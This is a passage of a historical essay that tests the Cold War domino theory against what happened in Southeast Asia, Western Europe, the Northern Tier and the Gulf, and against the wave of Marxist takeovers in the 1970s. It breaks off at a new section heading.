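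Thailand pursued accommodation in 1975 and 1976 and balanced against Vietnam from 1979. It did not bandwagon in Walt's sense in either period, because it never sided with the state that threatened it. Its relations with China are easy to misread because they served a different purpose in each period. In 1975 China was a source of the threat through the guerrillas it supported, and Thailand recognized Beijing to reduce that threat. By 1979 the threat came from Vietnam, and China was the strongest power willing to fight it.

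Thailand may have resisted Vietnam only because Vietnam and China fell out. If the two had remained partners, Thailand would have faced both with fewer American troops behind it, and might have accommodated them much more. The historical record does not rule this out. But the domino theorists did not say that their forecast depended on communist unity, which most of them took for granted.

### Scoring the forecasts

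Johnson's February 1965 list named Thailand, Indonesia, Burma and the Philippines. The table shows it alongside the CIA Board's June 1964 forecast. A cutoff of 1980 is reasonable because it allows five years for a process that believers in the domino theory often described as rapid.

| Country | Johnson, 1965 | CIA Board, 1964 | Position in 1980 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | Not on the list | Assumed lost already | Communist since 1975 | Nothing to score |
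| Cambodia | Not on the list | Might fall quickly | Communist since 1975; under Vietnamese occupation | Board right |
| Thailand | Falls | Turns neutralist, cooperates less with Washington | Non-communist; working with China and the United States against Vietnam | Johnson wrong; Board right about 1975–76 only |
| Burma | Falls | Little change | Non-communist bloc outsider under the same ruler | Johnson wrong; Board right |
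| Indonesia | Falls | Grows bolder against Malaysia | Anticommunist; Malaysia's partner in ASEAN | Both wrong |
| Malaysia (with Singapore in 1964) | Not on the list | Seeks a clear American defense commitment | Both non-communist, with defense ties to Britain, Australia and New Zealand | Board mostly wrong |
| Philippines | Comes under attack or falls | Pressure on bases, no change of policy | Ally with American bases on new terms; recognizes Beijing | Johnson wrong; Board mostly right |

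None of the four countries on Johnson's list fell to communism. The Board was right that nothing beyond Cambodia would quickly turn communist, though a simple prediction of no further communist takeovers outside Indochina would have been just as accurate. Its more detailed forecasts had mixed results. It was wrong about Indonesia and Malaysia because it could not have known that Indonesia's army would push Sukarno, the president behind the campaign against Malaysia, out of power in the two years after October 1965. It correctly expected that Taiwan would not align with Beijing and that Japan would keep its alliance with the United States, though the United States broke off relations with Taiwan to recognize Beijing in 1979.

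Comparing the forecasts with what happened is a little unfair to both sides, because they were predicting the effects of a defeat in the mid-1960s and the defeat came in 1975. Defenders of the war argue that the delay itself saved the other countries. The 1967 paper was written closer to the defeat, and Lawrence finds that events followed it almost exactly. That assessment is fair as to which countries became communist, but otherwise too generous. The paper rated a spectacular military defeat very unlikely, and Lawrence's description of America's Asian allies as remaining "strong and loyal" omits the Thai request for American troops to leave.

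The domino theory was right about two countries or none, depending on whether Laos and Cambodia count. McNamara's forecast of March 1964 named both, and both became communist in the same year as South Vietnam. Both also bordered South Vietnam, as the version of the theory based on armed force would require. The narrower claim that Hanoi's victory would bring communist rule to the rest of Indochina was correct.

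But Laos and Cambodia were battlefields long before the war ended. Hanoi moved troops and supplies through both countries, and the United States bombed both. The CIA estimated in 1968 that the communists already held about half the territory and a third of the population of Laos, and that regular North Vietnamese forces were the backbone of the insurgency there. When the Board assessed the consequences of defeat in 1964, it counted the loss of Laos as part of that defeat. Cambodia fell almost two weeks before Saigon, so Saigon's surrender cannot have caused it, although South Vietnam's collapse was already well under way and the American withdrawal had weakened both governments.

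Neither Cambodia nor Laos is an example of a government choosing to join the winning side. In Cambodia, Lon Nol's government fought until the Khmer Rouge overran it. Laos comes closer to a loss of will, because its anticommunist leaders gave up with little resistance after Saigon fell. But they also faced North Vietnamese troops inside the country without American air support, and fear of those troops is enough to explain why they fled.

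## Did the American war stop other countries from falling?

Saigon fell in 1975, ten years after the first American combat troops landed in Vietnam. Defenders of the domino theory argue that the other dominoes did not fall because the war had given neighboring governments time to grow richer and defeat their own communists. In their view, the theory was true in 1965 but no longer true by 1975.

*Singapore and the Vietnam war* (Ang, 2009) describes a talk to students in June 1966 in which Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, was already urging Southeast Asian countries to make the most of the time the war was buying them. He hoped the Americans would hold on through at least one more presidential election. In October 1967 he wrote to Johnson that his support for the war was "unequivocal," according to The Diplomat's *Lee Kuan Yew’s Singapore Bloomed in the Shadow of the Cold War* (2017).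 Walt Rostow, who worked in the White House, also argued that the war was buying time. Nixon thought the war had "diverted Peking" and had already bought that time, as he wrote in a 1967 article that Ngoei discusses in *The Vietnam War and the Regional Context*.

Lee gave a fuller version after the war. He recalled that in 1965 Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines faced armed communists, Singapore had a communist underground, and Indonesia was waging an undeclared war against Malaysia and Singapore. By 1975 all these countries were in better shape. He believed that if the United States had stayed out, they would have lost the will to resist and most of the region would have gone communist.

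### A forecast that defeats itself

In *The Domino Theory Reconsidered*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls the theory's predictions "self-reversing" when leaders correctly believe them, because those leaders will work hard to keep the first country from falling and to strengthen the rest. He imagines a history in which the United States contained North Vietnam and no neighbor turned communist, and says critics would unfairly count that outcome against the theory.

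The United States did not save South Vietnam, though, so Caplan's defense has to depend on what Washington did to strengthen the other countries. It therefore relies on Lee's argument about time.

Caplan also thinks the theory did better than its reputation suggests. He suggests that a numerate believer in 1954 would have predicted that three to five Southeast Asian countries would turn communist within five to ten years. Three did (South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia), but it took more than twenty years. Caplan calls this neither a decisive confirmation nor a crushing disconfirmation. But those three countries and North Vietnam made up Indochina, which Eisenhower had named as the first domino, and none of the countries he placed behind it fell.

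Still, Caplan is right that the survival of the other countries does not refute the theory, and some invented numbers show why. Take the five founding members of ASEAN, and suppose that three explanations start out equally likely. If the five were in danger and the war saved them, let the chance of all five surviving be 0.8. If they were never in much danger, let it be 0.95. If they were in danger and the war did nothing for them, let it be 0.1. Once we learn that all five survived, the probability of each explanation is its figure divided by the sum, 1.85:

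- In danger, and the war saved them: 0.8 / 1.85 ≈ 0.43
- Never in much danger: 0.95 / 1.85 ≈ 0.51
- In danger, and the war did nothing: 0.1 / 1.85 ≈ 0.05

The outcome makes it very unlikely that the countries were in danger and the war did nothing to protect them, but it barely helps us decide whether the war saved them or they were safe anyway. To decide, we need evidence on whether these governments were near collapse in 1965, whether a communist victory in Vietnam then would have toppled them, and whether American fighting there caused their recovery.

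### How close to collapse were they?

The Philippines had beaten its main insurgency more than ten years before the Marines landed in Vietnam. The Huks, peasant guerrillas with close ties to the Philippine communist party, had fought the Japanese occupation and launched a campaign against the new Philippine government in 1947. By 1950 they had it on the ropes. That August Ramon Magsaysay, the defense minister, began reorganizing the armed forces, with American equipment and American help in psychological warfare. The Huk leader, Luis Taruc, surrendered in 1954. As Ngoei notes, the communist party never again threatened the government's existence without its guerrillas. (The communists who started a new insurgency in 1969 had broken with the old party.)

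In Malaya, communists rose against British rule in June 1948, beginning the conflict the British called the Emergency. Nearly all of the party's members were ethnic Chinese. The guerrillas got food and recruits, sometimes by intimidation, from about half a million displaced Chinese living in makeshift housing around the jungles. The British forced these people into guarded settlements called New Villages. Guerrillas who came looking for food now risked attack and gave away the paths to their hideouts. British officers also routinely brutalized villagers they suspected of helping the guerrillas. By 1959 American officials counted fewer than 800 hard-core fighters, a tenth of the original force, hiding along the Thai border.

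Malaya had won its own war against the communists five years before the American escalation that supposedly rescued it. The Emergency officially ended in July 1960. According to Ang, the prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, then secretly sent South Vietnam the arms and equipment Malaya had used in that war.

The later history of the Malayan communists gives some support to Lee's view. Their leader, Chin Peng, recalled in his memoirs that the party decided in 1959 to abandon armed struggle, then reversed the decision to accommodate Beijing and Hanoi. China began funding the party in 1961. Foreign communists could therefore keep a beaten insurgency alive, but the CIA's 1968 count of its fighters showed that they did not restore its strength.

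In Singapore, Lee jailed his leading left-wing opponents without trial in February 1963. Chin Peng wrote that the arrests "shattered our underground network throughout the island." American analysts judged in December 1965 that the pro-communist Barisan Sosialis party could still challenge Lee if he failed to meet people's basic economic and political needs. But Ang finds that Washington was not overly concerned.

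Thailand was more exposed, because it was close to the fighting and its communists took up arms only in 1965. Yet its military rulers had been receiving American aid since 1950 and had used it to crush their opponents. The insurgency was just beginning, and they were not close to losing to it.

The region's leaders, however, warned that communism would spread if South Vietnam fell. Lee told an audience in March 1965 that if South Vietnam collapsed, Malaysia would be next on the communists' list after Cambodia and Thailand. The Tunku told a 1967 conference that without American help to Saigon, a communist military occupation of all Asia was only a matter of time. These statements are weak evidence because the leaders gained from making them. Ngoei argues that governments presented themselves as vulnerable "teetering dominoes" to get more American help. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines obtained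 tens of millions of dollars by promising battalions for Vietnam, but he sent only a small force and spent most of the money strengthening his own rule.

Lee was probably sincere. In 1966 he told India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, who had no American aid to offer him, that any non-communist who wanted the Americans out of Southeast Asia was a fool. But he was not a reliable forecaster. In 1969 he expected that if the United States withdrew, Thailand would fall, Malaysia and Singapore would be lost within five years, and Indonesia would go communist. In April 1973, soon after the last American combat troops left Vietnam, he said that Thailand and the others need not follow if South Vietnam fell. The mood, he said, was very different from 1954, after Dien Bien Phu, when everybody had thought communism was invincible. Four more years of war may have changed the mood, but they had not ended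 the insurgencies in Thailand, Malaysia or the Philippines.

### What would defeat in 1965 have done?

The Vietminh's victory over France in 1954, which Lee mentioned, is the closest thing to an earlier test of the theory. American intelligence noticed a marked increase in communist activity in Singapore afterwards, but the victory did not revive movements that were already losing. Chin Peng recalled that any lesson from it came too late for his party, which the British were by then clearly beating, and Taruc surrendered the same year. The comparison is imperfect, since the communists had won only the northern half of Vietnam and the United States quickly organized SEATO.

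In June 1964, before the escalation and before Indonesia changed sides, the CIA Board forecast that no country except possibly Cambodia would fall quickly. Because of that timing, the forecast is better evidence on this point than anything that happened in 1975.

The most dangerous possibility was that Malaysia and Singapore would be caught between a victorious Hanoi to the north and a hostile Indonesia to the south. President Sukarno had drawn close to China, and in 1963 he began the campaign against Malaysia known as Confrontation. But Britain was already defending Malaysia, and had mobilized about 60,000 military personnel and committed more than a quarter of the Royal Navy. A communist victory in Saigon would have frightened the Malaysians, but the British forces would have stayed.

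The answer also depends on which alternative to the war one considers. Herring (1991), in *America and Vietnam*, thinks the United States probably exaggerated the consequences of staying out. He adds that it may have made the consequences of defeat much worse by proclaiming Vietnam a test of its credibility. If so, abandoning Saigon in 1965 could have done more harm than never having promised to save it. A defender of the war can use this to justify Johnson's decision to fight, but it also implies that Washington had created some of the danger the war averted.

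### Indonesia, 1965–66

Indonesia is the strongest case for Lee's argument. It had about 100 million people and the third-largest communist party in the world, the PKI. Sukarno protected the party and used it as a counterweight to his conservative generals. In 1965, Indonesia was the only country beyond Indochina where communists had a real prospect of taking power.

On October 1 a group of left-leaning officers and some PKI leaders, including the party's chairman, D. N. Aidit, killed six generals. The plotters believed the army's right wing was planning to move against Sukarno. Major General Suharto took control of the army and blamed the whole party. Working with Muslim organizations, student groups and other anticommunists, the army then killed hundreds of thousands of people over about five months. Ngoei gives estimates of half a million or more dead, including many who were not communists.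 Suharto pushed Sukarno aside in 1966, and Indonesia broke relations with China the following year.

The United States helped the army. After a failed attempt to overthrow Sukarno in 1957 and 1958, it had turned to training, equipping and funding Indonesian officers. Embassy records described in the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified U.S. Embassy Jakarta Files Detail Army Killings* (2017) show that American diplomats kept track of which PKI leaders the army was executing. American officials also actively supported the army's efforts to destroy the left-leaning labor movement. The historian Bradley Simpson, in Monthly Review's *The United States and the 1965–1966 Mass Murders in Indonesia*, calls the extermination campaign "army-led and U.S.-backed."

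The United States could have trained Indonesian officers and supported Suharto without fighting in Vietnam. Indonesia therefore supports the bought-time argument only if the war itself affected what the generals did, perhaps by convincing them that the United States would stay in the region and that China would not dare to intervene.

Some American officials expected such an effect. In a March 1965 cable included in *Documents 113-141*, the embassy in Jakarta predicted that American determination in South Vietnam and other nearby countries would have a "salutary effect" on Indonesia's behavior over the longer run. The timing also fits, since American troops were arriving in Vietnam in large numbers when the Indonesian army attacked the PKI. But the cable was a prediction, and it concerned how Indonesia would act toward the United States rather than whether the generals would choose to destroy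 the PKI.

The evidence better supports the domestic explanation. The generals resented bearing the burden of Confrontation, feared that it would grow into a full-scale war with Britain, and had lost patience with Sukarno's ties to the PKI and China. Britain had also put direct pressure on the army by raiding across the border in Borneo. Then the plotters killed six of the generals' colleagues, which gave Suharto his opportunity. Before the struggle for power was settled, the CIA wrote in its *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* that the army's future policy was "not entirely clear" and might be strongly neutralist, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington was directing events.

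The United States had also helped create the threat in Indonesia. Its attempt to overthrow Sukarno embittered him and pushed him toward the PKI and Beijing. The United States later helped the people who ended the threat. The war in Vietnam may have encouraged them, but there is little evidence that it did.

### Bundy and McNamara look back

McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser until early 1966, later argued that a domino effect had been a serious prospect in the 1950s and early 1960s, and that the destruction of the PKI made it much less likely. His view helps justify the decision to escalate in 1965 but weakens the case for continuing the war. If the danger shrank within months of the first landings, the war could have done little after that to keep other countries from falling, and the great majority of the Americans killed in Vietnam died after 1965.

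Officials in Washington did not draw this conclusion at the time. Johnson did speak of a "domino theory in reverse" in 1967, after Indonesia turned against China, but he kept fighting. Simpson writes in Monthly Review that the PKI's destruction made Moscow and Beijing more anxious to hold firm in Vietnam, since another defeat would further undermine their credibility as revolutionary powers.

Robert McNamara changed his mind about the domino theory. In an April 1965 interview with the New York Times, summarized in *McNamara in April 1965* (2017), he said the alternative to fighting was a Southeast Asia dominated by China, which he thought meant a "Red Asia." He conceded that North Vietnam might prove as independent of Beijing as Tito's Yugoslavia was of Moscow, but expected China to dominate anyway once the Americans left. Thirty years later he said, "I think we were wrong." He no longer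 believed that losing Vietnam would have led to communist control of Asia, and pointed out that "it didn't lead" to it. According to Ngoei, he also admitted that he and his colleagues had not grasped how much Suharto's rise reduced the American stake in Vietnam.

His admission about Indonesia is the more useful of the two. Asia did not go communist after 1975, but that cannot show what would have happened in 1965, and anyone who accepts Lee's argument will credit the war for that outcome.

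### Money, insurgents and Cambodia

The war's best-supported benefit is economic. The Diplomat reports that American military purchasing for Vietnam provided 15 percent of Singapore's national income in 1967. But a 1970 study by the Singaporean economist Lim Chong Yah, which Ang cites, found that the war contributed relatively little to the country's gross domestic product. Lim thought that even a complete end to trade with South Vietnam would do far less damage than the British military withdrawal. The two findings may measure different things, since a refinery can sell the Americans a lot of fuel even though most of the fuel's value comes from imported crude oil. A history dissertation, *The “Buying time” concept in Southeast Asia* (2024), concludes that the war contributed significantly to development in Singapore and Indonesia but not in Malaysia.

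Growth may have made these governments harder to overthrow, but that would not mean they would have fallen without it. Maguire, in *Brian Cuddy and Frederik Logevall (eds.), The Vietnam War in the Pacific*, reports that the historian Mattias Fibiger agrees that the war drove economic growth in the region but finds that it also contributed to the rise of authoritarian governments. Fibiger also objects that the bought-time argument leaves out the people the war killed and the environmental damage it caused.

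The insurgencies do not fit Lee's argument. If the war had given governments time to defeat their guerrillas, the guerrillas should have been weaker in 1975 than in 1965. In Malaysia they were about as weak as before, in Thailand they were stronger, and in the Philippines the new insurgency was growing.

The war may also have helped bring Cambodia under communist rule. Sihanouk had kept the country out of full-scale war until Lon Nol overthrew him in 1970. Indonesian officers had secretly invited Cambodian officers to study how they had removed Sukarno, and Indonesia sent Lon Nol 25,000 rifles. After the coup, Sihanouk joined forces with the Khmer Rouge. Lee himself told American leaders in May 1975 that the Khmer Rouge would never have won without Sihanouk. Cambodia might have become communist anyway once Hanoi won, but an assessment of how many countries the war saved should also consider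 whether it contributed to Cambodia's fall.

### What evidence could settle it?

A Los Angeles Times (1995) opinion piece sympathetic to the war concedes that "no one can prove cause and effect" between the war and Southeast Asia's later success. Even so, Lee's case would be much stronger if Chinese or Vietnamese records showed that Beijing or Hanoi had planned a major push into Thailand or Malaysia in 1965 and dropped it because of the American buildup. It would also help if Indonesian generals had told one another that the American presence in Vietnam made it safe to act, or if the Thai cabinet had prepared to settle with Hanoi and then changed its mind when the Marines landed. The case would be weaker if the generals' papers dealt only with Sukarno, the PKI and Confrontation, or if Southeast Asian leaders privately rated their own communists as a minor problem while warning Washington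 of collapse.

On the available evidence, the American war probably did not keep Malaysia, Singapore or the Philippines from falling to communism, because their main communist movements were already beaten or badly weakened. The claim that it did is more plausible for Thailand, and for Indonesia in the few months before October 1965. Many of the records needed to test this further are closed. In 2009, Ang found that the files of Singapore's foreign and defense ministries were still closed.

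## Did allies turn to the Soviet Union as it gained ground?

Western Europe and the Persian Gulf mattered more to the United States than Southeast Asia did, and by the mid-1970s many Western officials and commentators feared for both. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, so an American president who used them to defend Hamburg would risk an attack on American cities. Marxist movements were taking power in Africa, some of them with Soviet weapons. In December 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and installed a new leader. Wriggins notes in *Pakistan's Search for a Foreign Policy After the Invasion of Afghanistan* that this was the first time Moscow had committed troops outside the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe.

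The fear was that countries such as West Germany and Saudi Arabia would keep their own governments and economies but avoid anything that might anger Moscow. Few people expected them to join the Soviet bloc. This fear rested on the bandwagoning view that, as Schweller describes it, small local disruptions cascade through the whole system. A defeat in Saigon could then make the government in Bonn less willing to defy Moscow.

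### The fear of Finlandization

*Finlandization* meant that a formally independent state deferred to Moscow in foreign policy, as Finland supposedly did. Accounts of the word's origin differ. Singleton, in *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'*, names the German political scientist Richard Löwenthal as one of the first academics to use it, in December 1962. History Today's *Finland and Finlandization* dates his use to 1961. Holmila and Ahonen (2022), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, trace the word to debates about Austrian neutrality in the 1950s. It caught on around 1970, when West German conservatives used it against Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of improving relations with the Soviet bloc.

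*Finlandization Is Not a Curse Word* quotes a July 1972 warning by the journalist Arnaud de Borchgrave, a senior editor at Newsweek, that Western Europe risked being "effectively dominated" in foreign affairs. He repeated the warning around the time Saigon fell, in a report on the mood in Europe, a copy of which is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. De Borchgrave (1975) wrote that the stage was set for "the progressive 'Finlandization' of West Europe." He predicted that European leaders would see a paralyzed America and decide not to provoke Moscow. NATO would gradually wither away, and the Kremlin would then want an unacknowledged veto over the appointment of ministers. In a note on the report, President Gerald Ford called it "terrific" and asked for copies to go to his top staff, selected congressional leaders and his speechwriters.

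Most of de Borchgrave's sources were unnamed officials, and their views do not quite fit the domino theory. They had expected the communist victory in Indochina, but they were appalled by the conduct of Congress, which they thought could withdraw American protection from Europe just when Europe needed it.

Others made similar forecasts. The historian Walter Laqueur published an essay on the "specter of Finlandization" in 1977. General Bernard Rogers, a former NATO supreme commander, said in the 1980s that withdrawing 100,000 American troops would lead the European members "to start to accommodate to the East." President Ronald Reagan asked in April 1983 which ally would still trust the United States if Central America fell.

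Finland was a poor guide to how Western Europe would behave. It shared a border of about 1,300 kilometers with the Soviet Union, had fought it twice between 1939 and 1944, and had lost territory to it. Finland had no allies, and its leaders assumed nobody would help them in a war between the blocs. In a 1948 treaty, they promised to resist any Western attack on the Soviet Union through Finland. Western Europe, by contrast, had American troops on its soil, British and French nuclear weapons, and a combined economy larger than the Soviet one.

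Finland was less obedient than the word "Finlandization" suggests. It rejected Soviet requests for joint military exercises in the 1970s and signed a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1973. But its government stayed silent when Soviet troops invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and a leading Helsinki publisher declined to publish Solzhenitsyn's *Gulag Archipelago*. Holmila and Ahonen blame the Finns for much of this deference, above all Urho Kekkonen, president from 1956 to 1982, who used his Soviet connections against domestic rivals. They find that Moscow backed down when the Finns set limits, but that the Finns did so far too rarely.

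The pessimists have a reasonable point, since politicians can defer to a strong neighbor without receiving an order. The absence of Soviet ultimatums to Bonn therefore proves little. A better test is what West European governments did when Moscow strongly and publicly objected to their plans.

### NATO's missiles

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, argued in a London speech in October 1977 that nuclear parity between the superpowers made the Soviet advantage within Europe more dangerous. Those who predicted Finlandization shared his worry about parity, but Schmidt wanted the West to restore the balance.

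In October 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, tried to prevent a NATO response by offering to withdraw 20,000 troops and 1,000 tanks from East Germany and warning West Germany against accepting new American missiles. On December 12 the NATO ministers nevertheless agreed to deploy 572 of the missiles in five countries from 1983, while offering to negotiate limits with Moscow. They agreed to this about two weeks before the invasion of Afghanistan, so they were not reacting to it.

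The decision set off some of the largest demonstrations in postwar European history. About 300,000 people gathered in Bonn in October 1981. Two years later, organizers claimed more than a million demonstrators across West Germany on a single day, and roughly half a million people marched in The Hague. Communists helped organize some of the protests, and Moscow encouraged them. But many protesters feared that the missiles would turn their countries into a nuclear battlefield. The 1980 European Nuclear Disarmament appeal, signed by thousands of activists, called on Moscow to stop producing SS-20s and on Washington to abandon its own missiles.

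Governments that supported the missile deployment won elections in West Germany in March 1983 and in Britain that June, though voters also had the economy and, in Britain, the Falklands War in mind. François Mitterrand, France's Socialist president, urged the West German parliament to go ahead, even though France was not due to receive any missiles and his cabinet included communists. The parliament approved the deployment on November 22, 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks the next day, but the missiles kept arriving.

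| Host country | Missiles planned in 1979 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | Deployment began in November 1983 |
| Britain | 160 cruise | Deployment began in November 1983 |
| Italy | 112 cruise | Deployment began in late 1983 |
| Belgium | 48 cruise | Deployment began in March 1985 |
| Netherlands | 48 cruise | Government agreed in November 1985; no missiles arrived before the 1987 treaty |

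In December 1987 the two superpowers signed a treaty eliminating this whole class of missiles, including the SS-20s.

The result was closer than it looks in the table. By November 1983 Schmidt's Social Democrats were out of office and had turned against the missiles, voting overwhelmingly to oppose them at a party congress. Britain's Labour Party also opposed them. If either party had won in 1983, Moscow might have got much of what it wanted. But a West Germany that refused the missiles would still have had a large army and hundreds of thousands of allied troops, and the Social Democrats did not propose leaving NATO.

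De Borchgrave's more specific warnings also failed to come true. He had pointed to the Dutch socialists' opposition to buying the American F-16 fighter, but in June 1975, a month after Ford read the report, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Norway chose it together. He also wrote that American planners saw little they could do to stop Portugal, and perhaps Italy and Greece, from going communist, but none of the three did. Greece had left NATO's military command in 1974 in anger over Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, but it returned in 1980. Spain joined the alliance in 1982.

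West European governments did defy Washington over trade. They kept buying Soviet gas and helping to build a new pipeline from Siberia, and when Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying the pipeline in 1982, even Margaret Thatcher resisted. A pessimist could fairly call this accommodation, but the same governments were preparing to host missiles aimed at the Soviet Union, which a Finlandized government would hardly have done.

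Events tested the claim that losses in Asia and Africa, together with nuclear parity, would be enough to make Western Europe defer to Moscow while American troops were still there. General Rogers was forecasting the effects of an American withdrawal that never took place, so the missile decision does not show how Western Europe would have behaved after one.

### Four countries close to the Soviet Union

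Turkey and Iran bordered the Soviet Union, and only a narrow strip of Afghanistan separated Pakistan from it. *A Mounting Soviet Threat to the Northern Tier* (Phillips 1983), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described these three countries as the chief barrier shielding the Gulf's oil fields. The three had less protection than West Germany, so if Soviet strength frightened countries into deference, it should have done so there.

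Walt traced the alliances of these three countries and India from the 1940s into the 1980s in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988). He asked whether his balance-of-threat theory explained them better than bandwagoning or balance-of-power theory, which predicts that states join against the strongest state.

The difference between power and threat matters because the United States was the stronger superpower. By Walt's figures, it produced about 40 percent of the world's output in 1950, compared with 13.5 percent for the Soviet Union. A government that balanced only against power should have leaned toward Moscow. But the Soviet Union was nearby and had made demands on its neighbors, while the United States was an ocean away. The shah of Iran told American officials during the Second World War that he valued the United States because it had "no contiguous frontiers" with Iran.

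**Iran** came closest to giving in, in 1946. Soviet troops stayed in the north after the British and Americans had left, and local rebels set up separate governments there. By August, the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had negotiated in Moscow, agreed to an oil deal and brought three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. But he had made the oil deal subject to approval by a hostile parliament, which later rejected it. By September he had decided that conciliation was not working. The shah had him remove the Tudeh ministers on October 17, and the United States announced a sale of military equipment on October 28.

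Walt stresses this order of events because it means Iran turned against the Tudeh before it had a firm American commitment. Ambassador George Allen had earlier told the Iranians to rely on the United Nations. But several historians think Allen's private encouragement in October was decisive, and he did press Qavam to act against the Tudeh six days before the ministers left. In 1949 the shah told Truman that Iran had always resisted the Russians with its "bare hands," but he was also asking for American help.

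**Turkey** faced Soviet demands in 1946 to share control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The Turks said they would resist by force, alone if necessary, and then sought NATO membership until the alliance admitted them in 1952. They improved relations with Moscow after quarrels with Washington over Cyprus, including an American arms embargo in the 1970s. But they stayed in NATO and signed a new defense agreement with the United States in 1980.

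**India** was the friendliest of the four to Moscow. It signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in August 1971, bought most of its weapons there, and abstained when the United Nations General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave Afghanistan. India seems to have sided with Moscow more because of threats from its neighbors than because Soviet power was rising. It had lost a border war to China in 1962 and expected to fight Pakistan again in 1971. Pakistan had Chinese and American support, and the Soviet Union was the one great power willing to offset it. India also rejected Soviet proposals for an Asian security system and bought British and French aircraft to avoid depending on one supplier.

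Pakistan is the most useful case for the years after Vietnam. It had joined American alliances mainly to get help against India, but Washington cut off arms during the 1965 war with India and economic aid in 1979 over Pakistan's nuclear program. Pakistan therefore had strong reasons to distrust Washington when Soviet troops arrived on its northwestern border. It kept talking to the Soviets, but it also became the main base and supply route for the Afghan guerrillas fighting them, and in 1981 it accepted a large American aid package that included F-16s. If doubts about American promises led to deference, Pakistan should have settled with Moscow instead.

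Walt concludes that perceived threat explains these alliances better than power alone, and that none of the four governments made a habit of bandwagoning. Iran's 1979 revolution ended its alignment with the United States, but the new government distrusted Moscow at least as much as the shah had. Walt's study is strong evidence against a general slide toward the Soviet Union, but weaker evidence that superpower strength drove these countries' choices at all, because India and Pakistan were mostly worried about each other. Domestic threats can matter too. *Strategic Alignments Under Fire*, a later study of the shahs' alliances between 1925 and 1979, finds that Walt's theory explains Iran better once it includes the shahs' concern with staying in power.

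### The Gulf monarchies

The oil-producing monarchies of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman founded the Gulf Cooperation Council in May 1981 to coordinate their policies. They had seemed more likely to defer to the Soviet Union, because they were rich, thinly populated and weak, and had watched the United States fail to save the shah of Iran in 1979. They held joint military exercises from 1983 and later set up a small common force.

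The council's members were weak states drawing together under threat, but they worried more about Iran and the Iran-Iraq war than about the Soviet Union. Iran's new rulers were calling for the overthrow of monarchies, and Iraq's invasion of Iran in September 1980 had started a major war nearby. The members also disagreed about the superpowers. Oman had given American forces access to its bases in 1980, while Kuwait wanted both superpowers kept out of the Gulf. The council's founding is therefore only modest evidence about how states respond to Soviet power.

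The members' dealings with Moscow are better evidence. Saudi Arabia, which had no diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union, helped pay for the Afghan guerrillas and bought American radar aircraft. Kuwait bought some Soviet weapons, and Oman and the United Arab Emirates opened relations with Moscow in 1985. After Iranian attacks on shipping, Kuwait asked both superpowers in 1986 and 1987 to protect its tankers. It chartered three Soviet tankers and put eleven of its own under the American flag. Kuwait was using Soviet interest to get more from Washington, much as Marcos had used talks over American bases after 1975.

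### Was there a global wave?

The American writer Michael Lind offers a better argument for the domino theory than the forecasts about Europe. In *Vietnam: The Necessary War* (1999), he concedes that the theory failed within Southeast Asia but argues that a global wave of communist gains followed the American defeat. There was a wave, and the table lists ten countries where Marxist or strongly left-wing governments took power in the 1970s, the decade in which Saigon fell (April 30, 1975).

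| Country | Date | How the new government took power |
|---|---|---|
| Benin | October 1972 | Military coup; the regime adopted Marxism-Leninism in 1974 |
| Ethiopia | September 1974 | Soldiers deposed the emperor after mutinies, strikes and famine |
| Guinea-Bissau | September 1974 | Portugal recognized its independence |
| Madagascar | June 1975 | Officers chose a radical leader after an assassination |
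| Mozambique | June 1975 | Independence from Portugal |
| Cape Verde | July 1975 | Independence from Portugal |
| Angola | November 1975 | Independence from Portugal during a civil war |
| Afghanistan | April 1978 | Coup by communist officers |
| Grenada | March 1979 | Armed takeover by a left-wing party |
| Nicaragua | July 1979 | Revolution against the Somoza dictatorship |

Four of the ten were Portuguese colonies that gained independence because of events in Lisbon. Portugal had been fighting guerrillas in Angola since 1961, in Guinea-Bissau since 1963 and in Mozambique since 1964. Portuguese officers who were tired of these wars overthrew the dictatorship on April 25, 1974, a year before Saigon fell, and decided to give up the empire. In September 1974 they agreed to hand Mozambique to its main guerrilla movement, which was already Marxist. The officers in Benin and Ethiopia had also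 seized power before Saigon fell.

Lind's defenders can argue that the starting point should be 1973, when the last American combat troops left Vietnam and the United States was clearly losing interest, rather than April 1975. That would account for the timing, but it would not show that Vietnam caused the seizures of power in Portugal and Ethiopia. Portuguese officers already knew that their own wars were going badly. Ethiopia's soldiers mutinied over pay and conditions, and the emperor's government had tried to conceal a famine. Showing that Vietnam mattered would require evidence that it encouraged the people who seized power or discouraged their opponents.

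The Vietnam War probably helped the Marxists in Angola by making the United States less willing to intervene, which is different from frightened governments joining the winner. Three movements were competing for power there, and the Marxist one won with Soviet weapons and thousands of Cuban troops. The CIA was secretly arming its rivals until December 1975, when the Senate voted to cut off the money. Senators who feared another Vietnam supported the cutoff. But South Africa had also invaded to fight the Marxists, which made American involvement harder to defend and won the Marxists sympathy in Africa. The Vietnam War might also have encouraged Moscow to take risks in Africa, but judging that requires Soviet evidence.

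Of the ten, Ethiopia most resembles an American ally changing sides, because it had hosted an American communications base for decades. Its military rulers broke with Washington in 1977, after the Carter administration cut aid over human rights. They were then facing rebellion in Eritrea and an invasion by Somalia, and Moscow was willing to send far more weapons than Washington was. Their need for help against Somalia had little to do with the fall of Saigon.

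### States that left the Soviet side

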